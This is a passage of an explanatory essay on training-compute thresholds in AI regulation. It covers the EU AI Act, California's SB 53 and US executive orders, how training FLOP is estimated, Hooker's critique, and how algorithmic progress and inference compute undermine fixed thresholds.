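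Either step could fail without the other. If Steven Byrnes is right that a missing algorithm would produce advanced AI on modest hardware, a government could track every large cluster and still overlook such a system. Compute could also become harder to track even if the lesson holds. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warns that developers may learn to spread a training run over many sites. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning suits decentralized training because the devices need to exchange fewer updates.

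Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper weakens the case for this kind of regulation, because it implies that more developers can afford any fixed amount of computation each year. Large training runs have remained limited to a few developers because the leading companies increased their spending much faster than prices fell. Regulators therefore depend on this growth in spending, which Sutton's essay does not discuss.

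### The thresholds in law

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy imposes duties. The best-known thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

| Law or order | Threshold | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer must test the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
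| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to notify the government and share safety test results | No longer in force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer has transparency duties, which are stricter for large companies | In force |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None based on compute | The developer may give the government early access | In force, but voluntary |

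Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest the classification, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less compute. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

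California counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The National Law Review reports that the most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A state agency must review the definitions every year.

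US federal policy has moved away from compute. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), relies on tests of what a model can do. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a classified process that measures models' hacking abilities and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

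A capability test is a much more direct measure of danger than compute is, but a developer can estimate compute before training starts and compare it with a published threshold. WSGR Data Advisor points out that the 2026 order defines no standard for designating a model and keeps the record classified, so a developer has little basis for challenging a decision.

### Calculating a model's training compute

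For an ordinary transformer, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission (2025) applies the formula in its guidelines to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text:

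6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. It is also below 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as "general-purpose" and subject to the Act's lighter duties. The table also includes the two models that Sara Hooker compared in her case against scaling, and a larger hypothetical model.

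| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's example | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | None |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) |
| Invented model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) |

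The invented model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

Developers can also estimate computing power from the chips they use. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With Nvidia's H100 chip, which the Commission rates at 989 trillion operations a second, and 50% use, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 23 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $11 million. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the same run will cost about $1 million in six years. The threshold could then apply to many small companies, rather than the few giant ones it once covered.

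The Commission also had to decide what counts as training. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. When a small model is distilled from a larger one, the larger model's training compute does not count either, so the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability while staying far below the threshold. Compute estimates may be off by 30%.

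### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker asks whether Sutton is right. She accepts that scaling has brought large gains, but here too she cites Llama-3 8B and Falcon 180B against the lesson. If compute is a poor guide to performance, it should be a worse guide to risk, which also depends on how people train and use a model. For example, two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training.

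She also objects that no government has justified its number. For example, a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the biological threshold in the 2023 order about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals for international agreements that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

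The main reply is that a threshold is a first filter for choosing which models to examine, not a measure of how dangerous they are. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, calls thresholds one tool among many and treats capability tests as a supplement. A filter can rank some pairs of models wrongly and still work, as long as it catches the dangerous ones without catching too many others. Hooker's comparison of Falcon and Llama-3 8B is weak evidence about models above 10²⁵ FLOP, because both fall below that threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat large ones, but argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in those models first. This reply fits the finding by Zhang, Jin and colleagues that compute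 predicts the best achievable score better than it predicts any one model's score.

This reply is weaker for specialised systems. Sastry and colleagues accept that a specialised model might be dangerous even if it uses little compute, for example in military use, and that such models require other kinds of regulation.

Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a moving threshold. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with tests of specific risks. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. Her index would be a better guide to danger than compute alone. But a developer could not know before training whether a model would rank high enough to be examined, and regulators would examine the same share of models each year, whether all of them were harmless or most were dangerous.

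### Better methods move the line both ways

A fixed threshold also goes out of date as methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation of this kind. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance falls about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 5 × 10²³ in 2026. At Epoch AI's faster best guess of tenfold a year, it would take 10²², below even the Commission's level for a general-purpose model.

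Meanwhile, developers keep training larger models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The EU threshold could therefore miss models with abilities that once seemed alarming and catch many that are no longer near the frontier.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. California's law addresses harms defined in absolute terms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If better methods let smaller models cause such harm, the threshold should fall. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming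 test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

If an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute needed to reproduce it would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.3 years at the same 2.7-fold annual rate of progress, or in one year at the tenfold rate. Regulators could use that time to test the first models and prepare for ones that need less compute, but they could not rely on the threshold to contain the ability permanently.

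### Computation at answer time

Using more computation to answer a question can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing rules, finds that none attaches duties to *inference*, the computation a model uses after training. It suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length. The second model would fall below both the EU and California thresholds.

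Inference compute can be small compared with training compute. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the invented model with 400 billion parameters would use about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. A million such attempts would use 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.02% of its training compute, so counting them towards a threshold along with training would make little difference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* instead suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, so that a tenfold increase in inference would have the same effect whatever the starting amount.

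Such a measure is harder to use in law, because training compute is largely fixed before release, while each user can choose how long a model works on a problem. A defender of thresholds can answer that a weak model gains little from extra attempts at problems it can almost never solve. Regulators can also test a model with a lot of inference compute once it has crossed the threshold. Running a model for millions of people also takes large data centres, which regulators can find. But one group running a stolen or downloaded model on a single hard problem may need far less hardware, and a training threshold gives regulators no information about that use.

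### What the lesson can support

Sutton's argument gives regulators a reason to expect that the most capable systems will usually come from general methods using a lot of compute, but no reason to set a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. The lesson ranks approaches over the long run, and the ranking would be the same whether or not a model at the threshold could help build a weapon. What a model can do with a given amount of compute depends on the task, the data and the methods of the time. For example, under the Commission's guidelines, a program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to play chess is not a general-purpose model if it can do nothing else, even though it used ten times the compute level for one. Regulators have to test models near a threshold to learn what they can do, and test again as methods improve.
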